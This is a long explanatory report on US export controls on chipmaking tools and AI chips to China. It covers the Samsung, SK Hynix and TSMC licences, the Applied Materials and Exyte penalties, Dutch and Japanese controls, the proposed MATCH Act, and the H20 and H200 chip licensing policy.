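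By August 2025 BIS was calling the programme a loophole. Its *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed Samsung, SK Hynix and a plant in Dalian that SK Hynix had bought from Intel, with effect from 31 December. TSMC lost its waiver too. BIS expected the removals in its notice to add 1,000 licence applications and 495 hours of paperwork a year, or about half an hour per application. That estimate excludes the wait for a decision, which was the companies' concern. As Fortune (2025) reported, officials said they meant to license what the plants needed to keep operating, but Taiwan's economy ministry warned that the change would make operations at TSMC's Nanjing plant less predictable.

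BIS replaced the waivers with annual licences. Samsung and SK Hynix received theirs for 2026 in the last days of 2025, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. TSMC said its licence lets suppliers send controlled items to Nanjing without applying individually, in a statement quoted in *US grants annual approval to TSMC for chipmaking tool exports to China* (Jin and Lee, 2025). Day to day, this works much like the old waiver, but permission expires each year, so Washington can change the terms or withhold permission without revoking anything.

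The licences have not stopped Samsung and SK Hynix from modernising their Chinese flash-memory plants. Both companies are spending more on equipment for the plants through 2027, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026). Samsung says it is upgrading in close cooperation with Washington, but Kommersant's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026) reports that licensing difficulties limit how far the two companies can re-equip.

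Expansion has proved harder. SK Hynix wanted more American tools for Dalian and expected the extra output to help pay for flash-memory factories that its US subsidiary, Solidigm, would build in New York State for about $45 billion. Solidigm made the New York project conditional on licences for the tools. BIS still had not granted them on 4 December 2026, and Solidigm dropped the project, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). The state governor's office blamed the Trump administration, but the licensing delay may not have been decisive, because flash-memory prices were falling and one of the newspaper's sources said the weak market also contributed.

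### Applied Materials and Exyte

Two recent penalties show when a permitted sale becomes a violation. Applied Materials makes ion implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and until September 2020 it shipped the main equipment directly from there to SMIC. In spring 2020, expecting restrictions on some Chinese customers, it began planning what it called a "dual-build" process. BIS told the company by letter on 25 September that many items for SMIC now needed a licence. The next day a manager told staff to go into "hyper drive" on Korea. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List in December.

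The new route had three stages:

1. Staff in Gloucester partly built the modules for each SMIC order, then sent them to South Korea with nearly all the parts needed to finish them.
2. Applied Materials' Korean subsidiary and a contractor completed and tested the modules. Some modules needed no work and simply waited in storage.
3. The subsidiary shipped the equipment to SMIC in China, where installers added an outer enclosure and an automation unit from Singapore.

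Applied Materials sent equipment for 54 implanters this way between March 2021 and June 2022. Including two attempted shipments, the equipment was worth about $126 million.

The company's trade staff applied their "substantial transformation" test using a checklist that gave great weight to labour hours. When a shipment passed, they overrode the block in the company's export software.

BIS rejected this customs-law test and looked at where production began and where the parts came from. Applied Materials had started building each machine in the United States for a particular Chinese customer, and had sent almost all the remaining parts from there. The work in Korea therefore did not make the machines foreign-made, however many labour hours it took.

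Applied Materials admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $252.5 million, which is twice the value of the goods and, according to BIS, the most the law allows. The company must also complete two audits, and BIS can activate a suspended three-year export ban if the company breaks the terms. According to the order, the violations resulted from a misreading of the law, but the company was also under strong commercial pressure. It was applying for licences to ship from Gloucester at the time and feared that SMIC would turn to foreign suppliers before BIS answered.

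The settlement leaves the status of some tools assembled abroad unclear. BIS based its reasoning on a process that used few or no non-US parts, and the law firm ArentFox Schiff says the case leaves significant questions about foreign assembly with American components. A machine built in Malaysia from parts made in ten countries might well count as foreign-made, and its maker would then have to apply the de minimis and direct product rules.

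BIS penalised Exyte, a German company that designs and builds fabs, over much simpler goods. The *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH* lists 450 flowmeters, 352 pressure transmitters, 75 exhaust-stack flowmeters, six voltage protectors and one logic controller, all EAR99 and together worth about $2.85 million. Between March 2021 and March 2022, Exyte's Shanghai subsidiary arranged for suppliers in China to deliver them to SMIC's Beijing subsidiary, which was on the Entity List.

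Exyte knew who the customer was but did not realise that US law could require a licence for a sale between two companies in China. The goods were subject to the EAR, and the Entity List restricts transfers within a country as well as exports to it. Exyte reported itself and agreed to pay $1.5 million, about half the value of the goods. The January 2026 penalty was the first of several that year, and Kharon, a risk-research company, found that almost all of them involved goods for SMIC. An unlisted fab making older chips could have bought the same flowmeters without a licence.

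### Whether to close the gaps

Those who want to close the gaps argue that tools are one of the few places where a restriction can have a large effect, because China's chip industry still depends on foreign ones. Five Chinese companies that Washington restricts over their military ties were among the top 30 customers of all five big toolmakers between 2022 and 2024, according to The Standard's *US report says European giant others sell to Chinese military linked companies*. They included SMIC and Yangtze Memory Technologies, a maker of flash memory. The House committee wants the United States and its allies to ban sales to the whole country instead of to named companies. Such a ban would apply regardless of a fab's owner or stated products, and would prevent listed companies from getting machines through unlisted buyers.

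A ban of that kind would also hit factories making simple chips for cars and household goods, and American companies could lose sales while China still got the tools. In internal documents from 2020 and 2021, Applied Materials estimated that losing all its SMIC business would cost it more than $1 billion a year. It also concluded that foreign competitors could quickly supply most of what it sold there, and that the lost sales would be permanent. Toolmakers have an interest in saying this, but the company wrote these documents for its own managers, which makes them more persuasive than a lobbying document.

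Tighter rules can also help China's own toolmakers. Samsung and SK Hynix have been testing Chinese equipment in case the US limits shipments and maintenance, according to the Thai news outlet Bangkokbiznews (2026), which reports that Chinese tools are 20 to 30 per cent cheaper than Western ones. Orders from these two leading memory makers would bring Chinese suppliers money and experience.

The strength of these objections depends on the tool. A wider ban denies China a machine that only American companies can make, though those companies lose the sales. If a Japanese or Dutch company makes a good substitute, an American ban mostly shifts the order to that company, unless its government imposes the same limit. The MATCH Act, a bill now before Congress, is meant to bring about such matching limits.

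## Do the Netherlands and Japan apply the same limits, and can Washington make them?

Dutch and Japanese companies make several of the machines that Chinese fabs need most, and their governments restrict many of the same tools as the United States. But neither country blocks all supplies to advanced Chinese fabs, as BIS does, and ASML still maintains scanners in China. BIS has largely left the two governments to regulate these sales. Congress is now considering the MATCH Act, which would give them a deadline to adopt the American limits and have Washington impose those limits if they missed it.

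### What the two countries supply

No American company makes the scanners that print the finest patterns. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and its one competitor in immersion DUV scanners is Nikon, which sells far fewer. Canon makes older kinds of scanner and a nanoimprint machine. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, names ASML, Nikon and Canon as the MATCH Act's primary targets.

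Tokyo Electron's etching, deposition and cleaning machines compete with those of Applied Materials and Lam Research, so a Chinese fab that loses its American supplier can often buy from Tokyo Electron instead. The company also dominates the market for machines that coat wafers with resist and develop the resist after exposure, in which American companies have very little share.

A limit on lithography scanners therefore depends mainly on restricting Dutch and Japanese sales, because the United States has almost no supplier of its own. In etching and deposition, Washington needs Japan's help to keep Japanese companies from taking the orders that American companies lose.

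The dependence also runs the other way, since ASML makes the light sources for its DUV scanners in San Diego.

### Dutch and Japanese controls since 2019

In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), by the Dutch technology site IO+. Chinese chipmakers turned to DUV machines, which they could still buy freely.

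The United States, the Netherlands and Japan agreed on further limits in January 2023 but did not publish the terms. Japan's limits took effect that July and cover 23 types of equipment: eleven for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. The Japanese rules do not name China, but a sale there needs an individual licence, while exports to 42 friendly countries and territories go through a simplified procedure.

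The Dutch rules followed in September 2023. They require a licence to export some deposition tools and any immersion scanner with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less, which covers ASML's NXT:2000i and later models. In September 2024 the government extended the requirement to two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. BIS had already claimed control over sales of these two models to advanced Chinese fabs through its zero de minimis threshold. After the Dutch extension, ASML applied for licences to The Hague instead of Washington. The Dutch government added some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025.

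The Dutch list is at least as strict as the American one for scanners. ASML needs a Dutch licence to send an NXT:1980i to any buyer outside the European Union, whereas the American restriction on machines of that accuracy depends on what the buyer makes. However, the Dutch government decides each application itself and can approve a sale to a fab that makes older chips.

The larger differences are in how the rules control end use. The American rules can stop anything subject to the EAR, even a flowmeter, from reaching an advanced fab. Dutch and Japanese controls rely mainly on lists of goods. Both countries can also stop unlisted goods bound for weapons programmes or certain military uses, but neither has a general ban on supplying fabs that make advanced chips. A Japanese etching machine just below the thresholds on Japan's list can therefore go to a Chinese fab that could not get the American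 equivalent without a licence.

The limits on servicing also differ. American toolmakers generally need a licence to service machines at advanced fabs in China, while ASML still services machines there and supplies parts and software updates. In October 2022 ASML told its American employees to stop supporting Chinese customers because of the US restrictions on US persons. BIS relaxed those restrictions for companies from allied countries a year later.

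### The exemption in the December 2024 rules

In December 2024, BIS exempted shipments from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, from the licence requirements of its new foreign direct product rules. It did not exempt South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia. The cobalt-plating company in the earlier example was based in a country without an exemption. If it had been based in Japan, the Japanese government would have decided whether to allow the sale, even with an American-made chip in the control unit.

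BIS based the exemption on the controls that these governments already had or seemed likely to adopt. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, this followed an established pattern in which Washington adopted stricter limits first and gave the Netherlands and Japan time to catch up. The approach avoided a fight over jurisdiction with the governments whose cooperation Washington needed most, but it set no deadline for them to act.

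The gap that matters is in machines the allies make themselves, though supporters of the MATCH Act sometimes describe it badly. Vandenberg Coalition's *PRIMER* (2026) claims that current controls do not stop allies from buying American chip-making technology and reselling it to China, but an ally that resold a listed American tool to China would already need a licence from BIS.

### How many DUV machines China has

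Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and more than 300 are thought to be running in Chinese fabs, according to IO+. The 300 figure covers machines in use regardless of when the fabs bought them, so dividing the spending by it does not give a price per machine.

Both figures measure China's access to DUV technology in general, without separating immersion scanners from dry ones or giving the share at fabs that make advanced chips. Some of the machines will only ever make simple chips, but Chinese engineers have used DUV machines to produce Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

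ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects Chinese fabs to keep building in 2027 and beyond. Estimates of what ASML could lose under the MATCH Act vary mainly because the usual figure of $1 billion to $1.5 billion covers only servicing, while IO+'s figure of up to $9 billion covers all Chinese sales.

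### What the MATCH Act would do

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in the House on 2 April 2026, with supporters from both parties. Senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim announced a companion bill the same day, and its text (U.S. Senate, *MATCH Act*, 2026) is dated 13 April. The two versions differ slightly, mostly in tone, according to ChinaTalk.

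The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as Baumgartner introduced it, would give supplier countries 150 days to restrict specified tools for all of China and to stop supplying or servicing equipment at listed Chinese facilities. Later in April, Baumgartner offered a rewritten version, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which allows more time and softens several terms.

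| | Bill as introduced | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for supplier countries | 150 days after enactment | 240 days after enactment |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Tools covered at a minimum | All immersion DUV scanners; all cryogenic etchers, cobalt-deposition tools and tools for through-silicon vias; anything that already needs a licence | Everything in 3B001 and 3B002; DUV scanners defined by reference to 3B993; tools already under a presumption of denial |
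| Servicing at covered facilities | Licence needed, with a policy of denial | Licence needed |
| Facilities covered | Advanced fabs; facilities of SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong and Chinese toolmakers; many of their partners | Advanced fabs; facilities of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC that were under US restrictions on 1 January 2026; Chinese toolmakers |

The substitute defines lithography tools differently from the original but should cover the same machines. The original covers immersion scanners "regardless of overlay". The substitute borrows the definition of a DUV scanner from 3B993 but leaves out one of its conditions, apparently the overlay limit.

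Either version would also require Washington to extend its own China-wide restrictions to every American tool that the act covers, so American companies would lose some sales too. Existing foreign-owned fabs in China would be exempt as long as they stay foreign-owned. The exemption would cover the plants of Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, though they would still need their annual American licences.

Under the substitute, the Commerce and State Departments would have 90 days to identify the tools and facilities. They would begin negotiating with supplier countries on the day of enactment and report to Congress on the talks within 120 days. At 240 days they would have to certify that every supplier country had adopted equivalent controls or give Congress a list of those that had not. If the president signed such a law on 20 December 2026, the 240-day deadline would fall on 17 August 2027, and a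 full extension would move it to 16 October. Under the original bill, the deadline would fall on 19 May 2027.

The Commerce Department would then have to restrict tools from any country on the list. The bill treats a foreign machine as subject to American controls if it contains any controlled American content, or chips presumably made using American technology. Almost every modern tool meets that definition. Cheap parts that need no licence today could also count, so the bill would largely close the gap that lets unlisted Chinese toolmakers import them.

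The substitute also lets the department set conditions on the supply of components. It could let ASML have an American light source on condition that the finished scanner does not go to China. This would be easier to enforce than a claim over the whole machine, because ASML needs the part before it can ship the scanner. The department could also remove allied countries' current exemptions under the EAR, including those from December 2024. ChinaTalk notes that a company that ignored the new controls could face fines, seizure of assets and the loss of American technology.

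If a country later adopted equivalent controls, Washington could lift its own controls on exports from that country. It would have to reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the country had materially weakened its controls. Under the substitute, loose licensing would count as weakening, so American officials would have to keep watching how The Hague and Tokyo decided individual licence applications. The act would expire after five years.

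The bill would also leave the US government less freedom to bargain. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule during trade talks, but it could not do the same with the MATCH Act's requirements because Congress would have written them into law. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* treats this as a central purpose of the bill.

### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to the American Institute of Physics' legislative record, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. The bill's supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-July, senators planned to include it in a package of amendments to their version of the defence bill, along with two measures on AI chips, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA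 ride* (2026) from Senator Banks' office.

On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quoted Politico. His support mattered because his committee handles export controls.

Five days later it seemed the bill might still miss the deadline. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, called it too broad and said Congress might need until 2027 to amend it, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). But the negotiated defence bill, released late that day, includes the MATCH Act and the two chip measures, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish summary of reports by the South China Morning Post, Bloomberg and others.

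As of 9 December 2026, the MATCH Act is not law. The House Rules Committee was due to take up the defence bill that day, with final votes in both chambers to follow. Bloomberg expected Congress to adopt the new controls within days. A delay is still possible, partly because leaders might tie the defence bill to a temporary budget measure. Techkoll's account of the negotiated text gives no deadline for allies, and news reports in late November still gave the original 150 days.

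### The argument over the bill

The sponsors want to deny China "chokepoint" tools that it cannot make itself, whether they come from the United States or its partners, according to the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026). They also want American and foreign toolmakers to face the same limits. In line with this second aim, the substitute forbids any use of the deadline extension that would harm American companies' technological lead over competitors in allied countries.

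In *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), the Washington advocacy group FDD Action endorses the bill as a way to close the "allied gap". The group regards DUV lithography as the easiest place to control China's AI supply chain. It has a good case, since only two companies in the world sell immersion scanners.

ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argues that the act would speed up China's development of competing technology. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China and co-sponsored the bill, replies that China will build its own industry anyway and "ultimately push ASML and others out of the market". These claims are compatible, because China can be determined to replace ASML and still do it faster if its fabs have no alternative. A Chinese fab that can buy an ASML scanner has little reason to risk production on an unproven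 domestic one. The dispute is about how many years a ban would gain before Chinese machines were good enough, and neither side has given a convincing estimate.

The EUV decision of 2019 is the nearest precedent, and its results were mixed. Chinese companies still made advanced chips by falling back on DUV machines, but at greater cost. A ban on new immersion scanners would leave them with the machines they already own, so the servicing provisions may matter more than the ban on sales.

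Critics of those provisions warn that Chinese chipmakers could respond by taking their scanners apart, modifying them and copying them. A fab that tampers with a machine now risks losing the manufacturer's support, and a servicing ban would remove that deterrent. But keeping overlay within a nanometre or two takes regular calibration and replacement parts, so a fab without ASML's help would probably see its output suffer well before it had a working copy. The substitute allows a compromise, since it requires a licence for servicing but doesn't require regulators to refuse one.

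The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington deciding what ASML can sell. It called the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*) and also cited the economic risk (IO+, 2026, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*). Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, told parliament on 26 November that the United States should not determine export policy for Dutch companies. He planned talks in Washington on 9 and 10 December, as the defence bill was moving towards a vote. Maroš Šefčovič, the European trade commissioner, has also said that allies should agree export restrictions by consultation and not impose them on each other.

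Supporters can point out that the bill provides for months of diplomacy and lets Washington withdraw once an ally acts, but that only partly answers the objection. Before talks begin, the bill fixes most of what the allies must adopt, so an allied government would have little say over the limits, though it could choose whether its own officials or American ones enforced them.

Some critics also see a double standard, since Washington has let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a share of the proceeds. The two chip measures in the defence bill would weaken that complaint if they passed. ASML could also face heavy penalties under Chinese decrees adopted this year if it broke contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

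EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) reports that the Dutch government plans to ask Washington not to apply the act if it becomes law, and is working with the European Commission, Germany and France. Neither House version leaves much room for such a request. The only waiver is the one-time extension, which American officials could grant only if they certified that an allied government was already taking concrete steps towards matching controls. The Netherlands now refuses to take such steps, so it would have to change its position to get more time.

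## Which AI chips may be sold to China?

An American company can sell a weak AI chip to an ordinary Chinese customer without a licence. It needs one for chips above certain performance limits, and since January 2026 BIS has been willing to consider applications for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. Its default is still to deny applications for anything stronger. Very few licensed chips have reached mainland China, mainly because Beijing has held them back, and Nvidia stopped shipping them in November 2026.

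### How BIS measures a chip

An AI chip spends most of its time multiplying numbers and adding up the results. BIS's main measure, total processing performance (TPP), is based on how fast the chip can do this at its theoretical peak:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation.

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. Chips handle shorter numbers faster, so multiplying by the bit length makes different formats roughly comparable. Nvidia's H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives

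1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

With 16-bit numbers, the chip runs half as fast and gets the same score. If the formats give different scores, the highest one counts. The rule excludes the doubled speeds that manufacturers advertise for data in which many of the numbers are zero.

BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Only silicon with non-planar transistors counts towards the area. The H100 measures 814 mm², so its density is

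15,832 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) put both measures into ECCN 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips. A chip falls under the entry if it meets both conditions in any row of this table.

| Part of the entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
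| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

The density test stops designers from avoiding the TPP limit by selling smaller chips in larger numbers. If Nvidia cut the H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 limit. But the density would still be 19.4, so each would need a licence. To avoid the licence requirement, Nvidia would have to cut the H100 into ten pieces with a TPP of 1,583 each, and a customer would have to wire ten times as many chips together.

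The rule created a licence exception for the weaker chips in 3A090.b, which lets sellers export them to China if they notify BIS in advance and BIS does not object. Chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres fall outside both parts of the entry if their TPP is below 4,800.

### Why BIS replaced the 2022 test

The first version of 3A090, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on a measure much like TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. BIS included the second condition because chips that train a large model together have to share results constantly.

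Nvidia responded by slowing the connection. Its A100 chip scored 4,992 and had a 600 GB/s link. For China it sold the A800, which had the same score but a 400 GB/s link, so it needed no licence. It later sold the H800, a version of the H100 modified in the same way. BIS (2025) says it learned that chips outside the 2022 limits could offer "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. In October 2023 it brought the A800 and H800 under control by dropping the link condition, and it also added the density test.

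### The H20

Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

296 × 8 = 2,368.

That is 32 points below the 2,400 line. The H20 also had to stay below a density of 3.2, because its TPP was above 1,600. It uses the same 814 mm² piece of silicon as the H100 with much of the circuitry disabled, so its density is about 2.9. The same performance on a chip of 740 mm² or less would have needed a licence, so Nvidia in effect complied by using expensive silicon inefficiently.

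TPP measures arithmetic speed, which was low on the H20, but the chip had very fast memory. It could read about 4,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 for the H100. Memory speed matters for inference (running a finished model) because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each new piece of text. If the weights take up 50 GB, the H20 can read them 80 times a second and the H100 67 times. An H20 could therefore answer a single user faster than an H100, which has almost seven times its TPP. The H100 regains its advantage when it serves many users together, because it then does more arithmetic each time it reads the weights.

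In April 2025 BIS closed this gap without changing the thresholds, by telling Nvidia directly that the H20, and any chip matching its memory or link speed, now needed a licence for China. That summer the Trump administration reversed course and agreed to license the H20 in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. But at the end of July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it.

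### The January 2026 policy

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much stronger chip. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and faster memory. The rule that followed in January covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit.

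| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Review of a sale from the United States to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case, with conditions |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case, with conditions |
| Nvidia B300 | Well above 21,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

A seller gets case-by-case review only if it meets a long list of conditions:

- **American supply.** The chip must already be on sale in the United States. Exports must not delay any American order or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American customers.
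- **Volume.** Exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The rule counts this in TPP.
- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must check samples from every shipment, on American soil, before it leaves.
- **Customers.** The chips must not go to military, intelligence or weapons users, or to companies on the Entity List. The buyer has to describe its physical security and how it screens its own customers.
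- **Remote users.** If the buyer will rent out the chips, the seller must give BIS a list of intended users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

If Nvidia had shipped one million H200s to American customers, it could export up to 500,000 to China. But the cap applies to each product separately and counts shipments since the product's launch, so it doesn't hold China's total computing power to half of America's. American companies can keep buying newer chips that can't be sold to China, while their past purchases of the older model determine how many of that model China can buy. The cap also rules out exports of chips made only for China, such as the H20, because they have no American sales and their limit is therefore zero.

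Cloud companies and their customers must not transfer model weights trained on rented chips to any user who is not named on the licence, unless BIS agrees. BIS may not have intended it, but read literally, this condition could stop a developer that trains on rented H200s from publishing its model for anyone to download, as several leading Chinese developers do.

The policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes it will deny a licence if the chips would ship from a third country or if the buyer is a Chinese company's overseas subsidiary, according to law firm Morgan Lewis' guide to the rule, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

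These geographical limits also explain how Washington collects its share. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States for testing before it can export them under the policy. A 25 per cent tariff, announced the day before the rule took effect, applies when they arrive. The law firm Pillsbury sets out the chips it covers:

- TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s;
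- TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB/s.

The H200 falls within the first range and the MI325X within the second, and few other chips fit either. Chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and public bodies are exempt, so in practice the tariff applies to chips bound for China. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they later export, but the proclamation forbids this for the chip tariff. Pillsbury suggests that importers might still avoid the tariff by using a temporary import bond, which allows duty-free entry for testing. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the administration chose an import tariff.

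### What has reached China

Washington gave its approvals fairly quickly, and by May 2026 it had cleared sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

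In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong despite the approvals, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. Li (2026) also reported, in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, that more buyers had been licensed but shipments remained negligible.

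By then Beijing was the main obstacle, because it wanted to reduce China's reliance on American technology. That month officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could have limited numbers of H200s to train models, but were to give priority to Chinese chips for inference. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, according to a report cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

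ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200 deliveries in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company's American licence was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips. Most of these had to stay outside the mainland, in Hong Kong, which does not have the power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. If all ten approved companies had the maximum, the American allowances would total a million chips, at least five times what Beijing was reportedly prepared to admit.

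By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, and small quantities had arrived through intermediaries.

Nvidia's accounts point to a smaller trade. It sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips, whereas 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Nvidia may not have booked all the stored chips as sales, or the stockpile estimate may be too high.

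On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as chief executive the week before. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quoted Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, as saying that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace". The company set up a board committee to oversee export controls and related risks.

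BIS does not appear to have withdrawn the January policy, so sellers can still apply for a licence. But the policy now has little effect on Nvidia's sales, and Congress may restrict it. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would require the government to certify certain matters to Congress 30 days before approving the sale of any advanced AI chip to China.

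### Weaker chips in large numbers

Chinese companies have turned to chips that don't need a licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, at about $11,400 each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Nvidia designed the card for professional workstations, but the buyers mainly want it for inference. The exemption in 3A090 depends on how the manufacturer designs and markets a chip, so workstation cards do not lose it just because a customer puts thousands of them in a data centre.

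Chinese buyers may receive few of these cards soon. They have ordered more than six million, while Nvidia reportedly can make no more than three million worldwide in 2027. One source said buyers might get 5 to 10 per cent of their orders, or 150,000 to 300,000 cards for an order of three million. Commercial deliveries should begin in the first quarter of 2027, according to *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026).

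A year earlier, Chinese companies had shown little interest in a similar card, the RTX 6000D, because they hoped Washington would allow something better. They are now willing to order millions of weaker chips, which suggests that they are short of computing power and no longer expect licences to help much. Prices also suggest a shortage. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year before.

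### The argument over sales

BIS presents the sales as good for American industry. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Kessler said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The reasoning is that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips also write their programs for Nvidia's software, which makes it harder for them to switch to a Chinese supplier such as Huawei. The revenue also helps pay for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Huang said that the restrictions had cut Nvidia's share of China's market for AI data-centre chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. He called giving up that market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

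The tariff raised modest revenue in the only full quarter since deliveries began for which Nvidia has given a sales figure. On sales of $2.4 billion, it would have brought the Treasury $600 million if customs officers valued the chips at their full sale price.

The argument about dependence has a larger problem, because it assumes that Chinese companies are free to choose. Many would probably choose Nvidia if they could, judging by the orders for graphics cards. But Beijing has tried to allow American chips for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and to reserve inference for domestic suppliers. Sales on those terms would do little to keep China dependent, because Huawei and its competitors would keep a large protected market in which to improve while Chinese developers used American chips for training.

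Opponents of the sales want to limit Chinese developers' computing power and preserve the American lead in AI. The H200 has almost seven times the TPP of the H20, which Washington had restricted only months earlier. The 600,000 H200s reportedly in Hong Kong would have as much arithmetic capacity as about four million H20s. Opponents can also cite BIS's argument that military AI depends on advanced chips.

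Supporters answer that the H200 is no longer Nvidia's best chip and that the conditions keep it from military users. BIS says the conditions are meant to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States. But the alternatives available to Chinese developers matter more here than whether American companies have better chips. Chinese chips have yet to match the H200, and buyers are paying three times last year's price for it, so extra deliveries would relieve a shortage. The safeguards depend heavily on information from the Chinese customer, which American officials would find hard to check inside China.

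Critics of allowing exports have the stronger case on computing power, at least while Chinese chips are scarce and inferior. Supporters could still be right that a long ban gives Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise lack. But Beijing's import limits have the same effect, so allowing American exports does not by itself win those customers back.

John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, objected in a January letter to the Commerce Department that a worldwide shortage of memory chips could make the policy's supply conditions hard to meet. Every H200 for China uses memory that could have gone into a chip for an American customer.

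### Chips from foreign foundries

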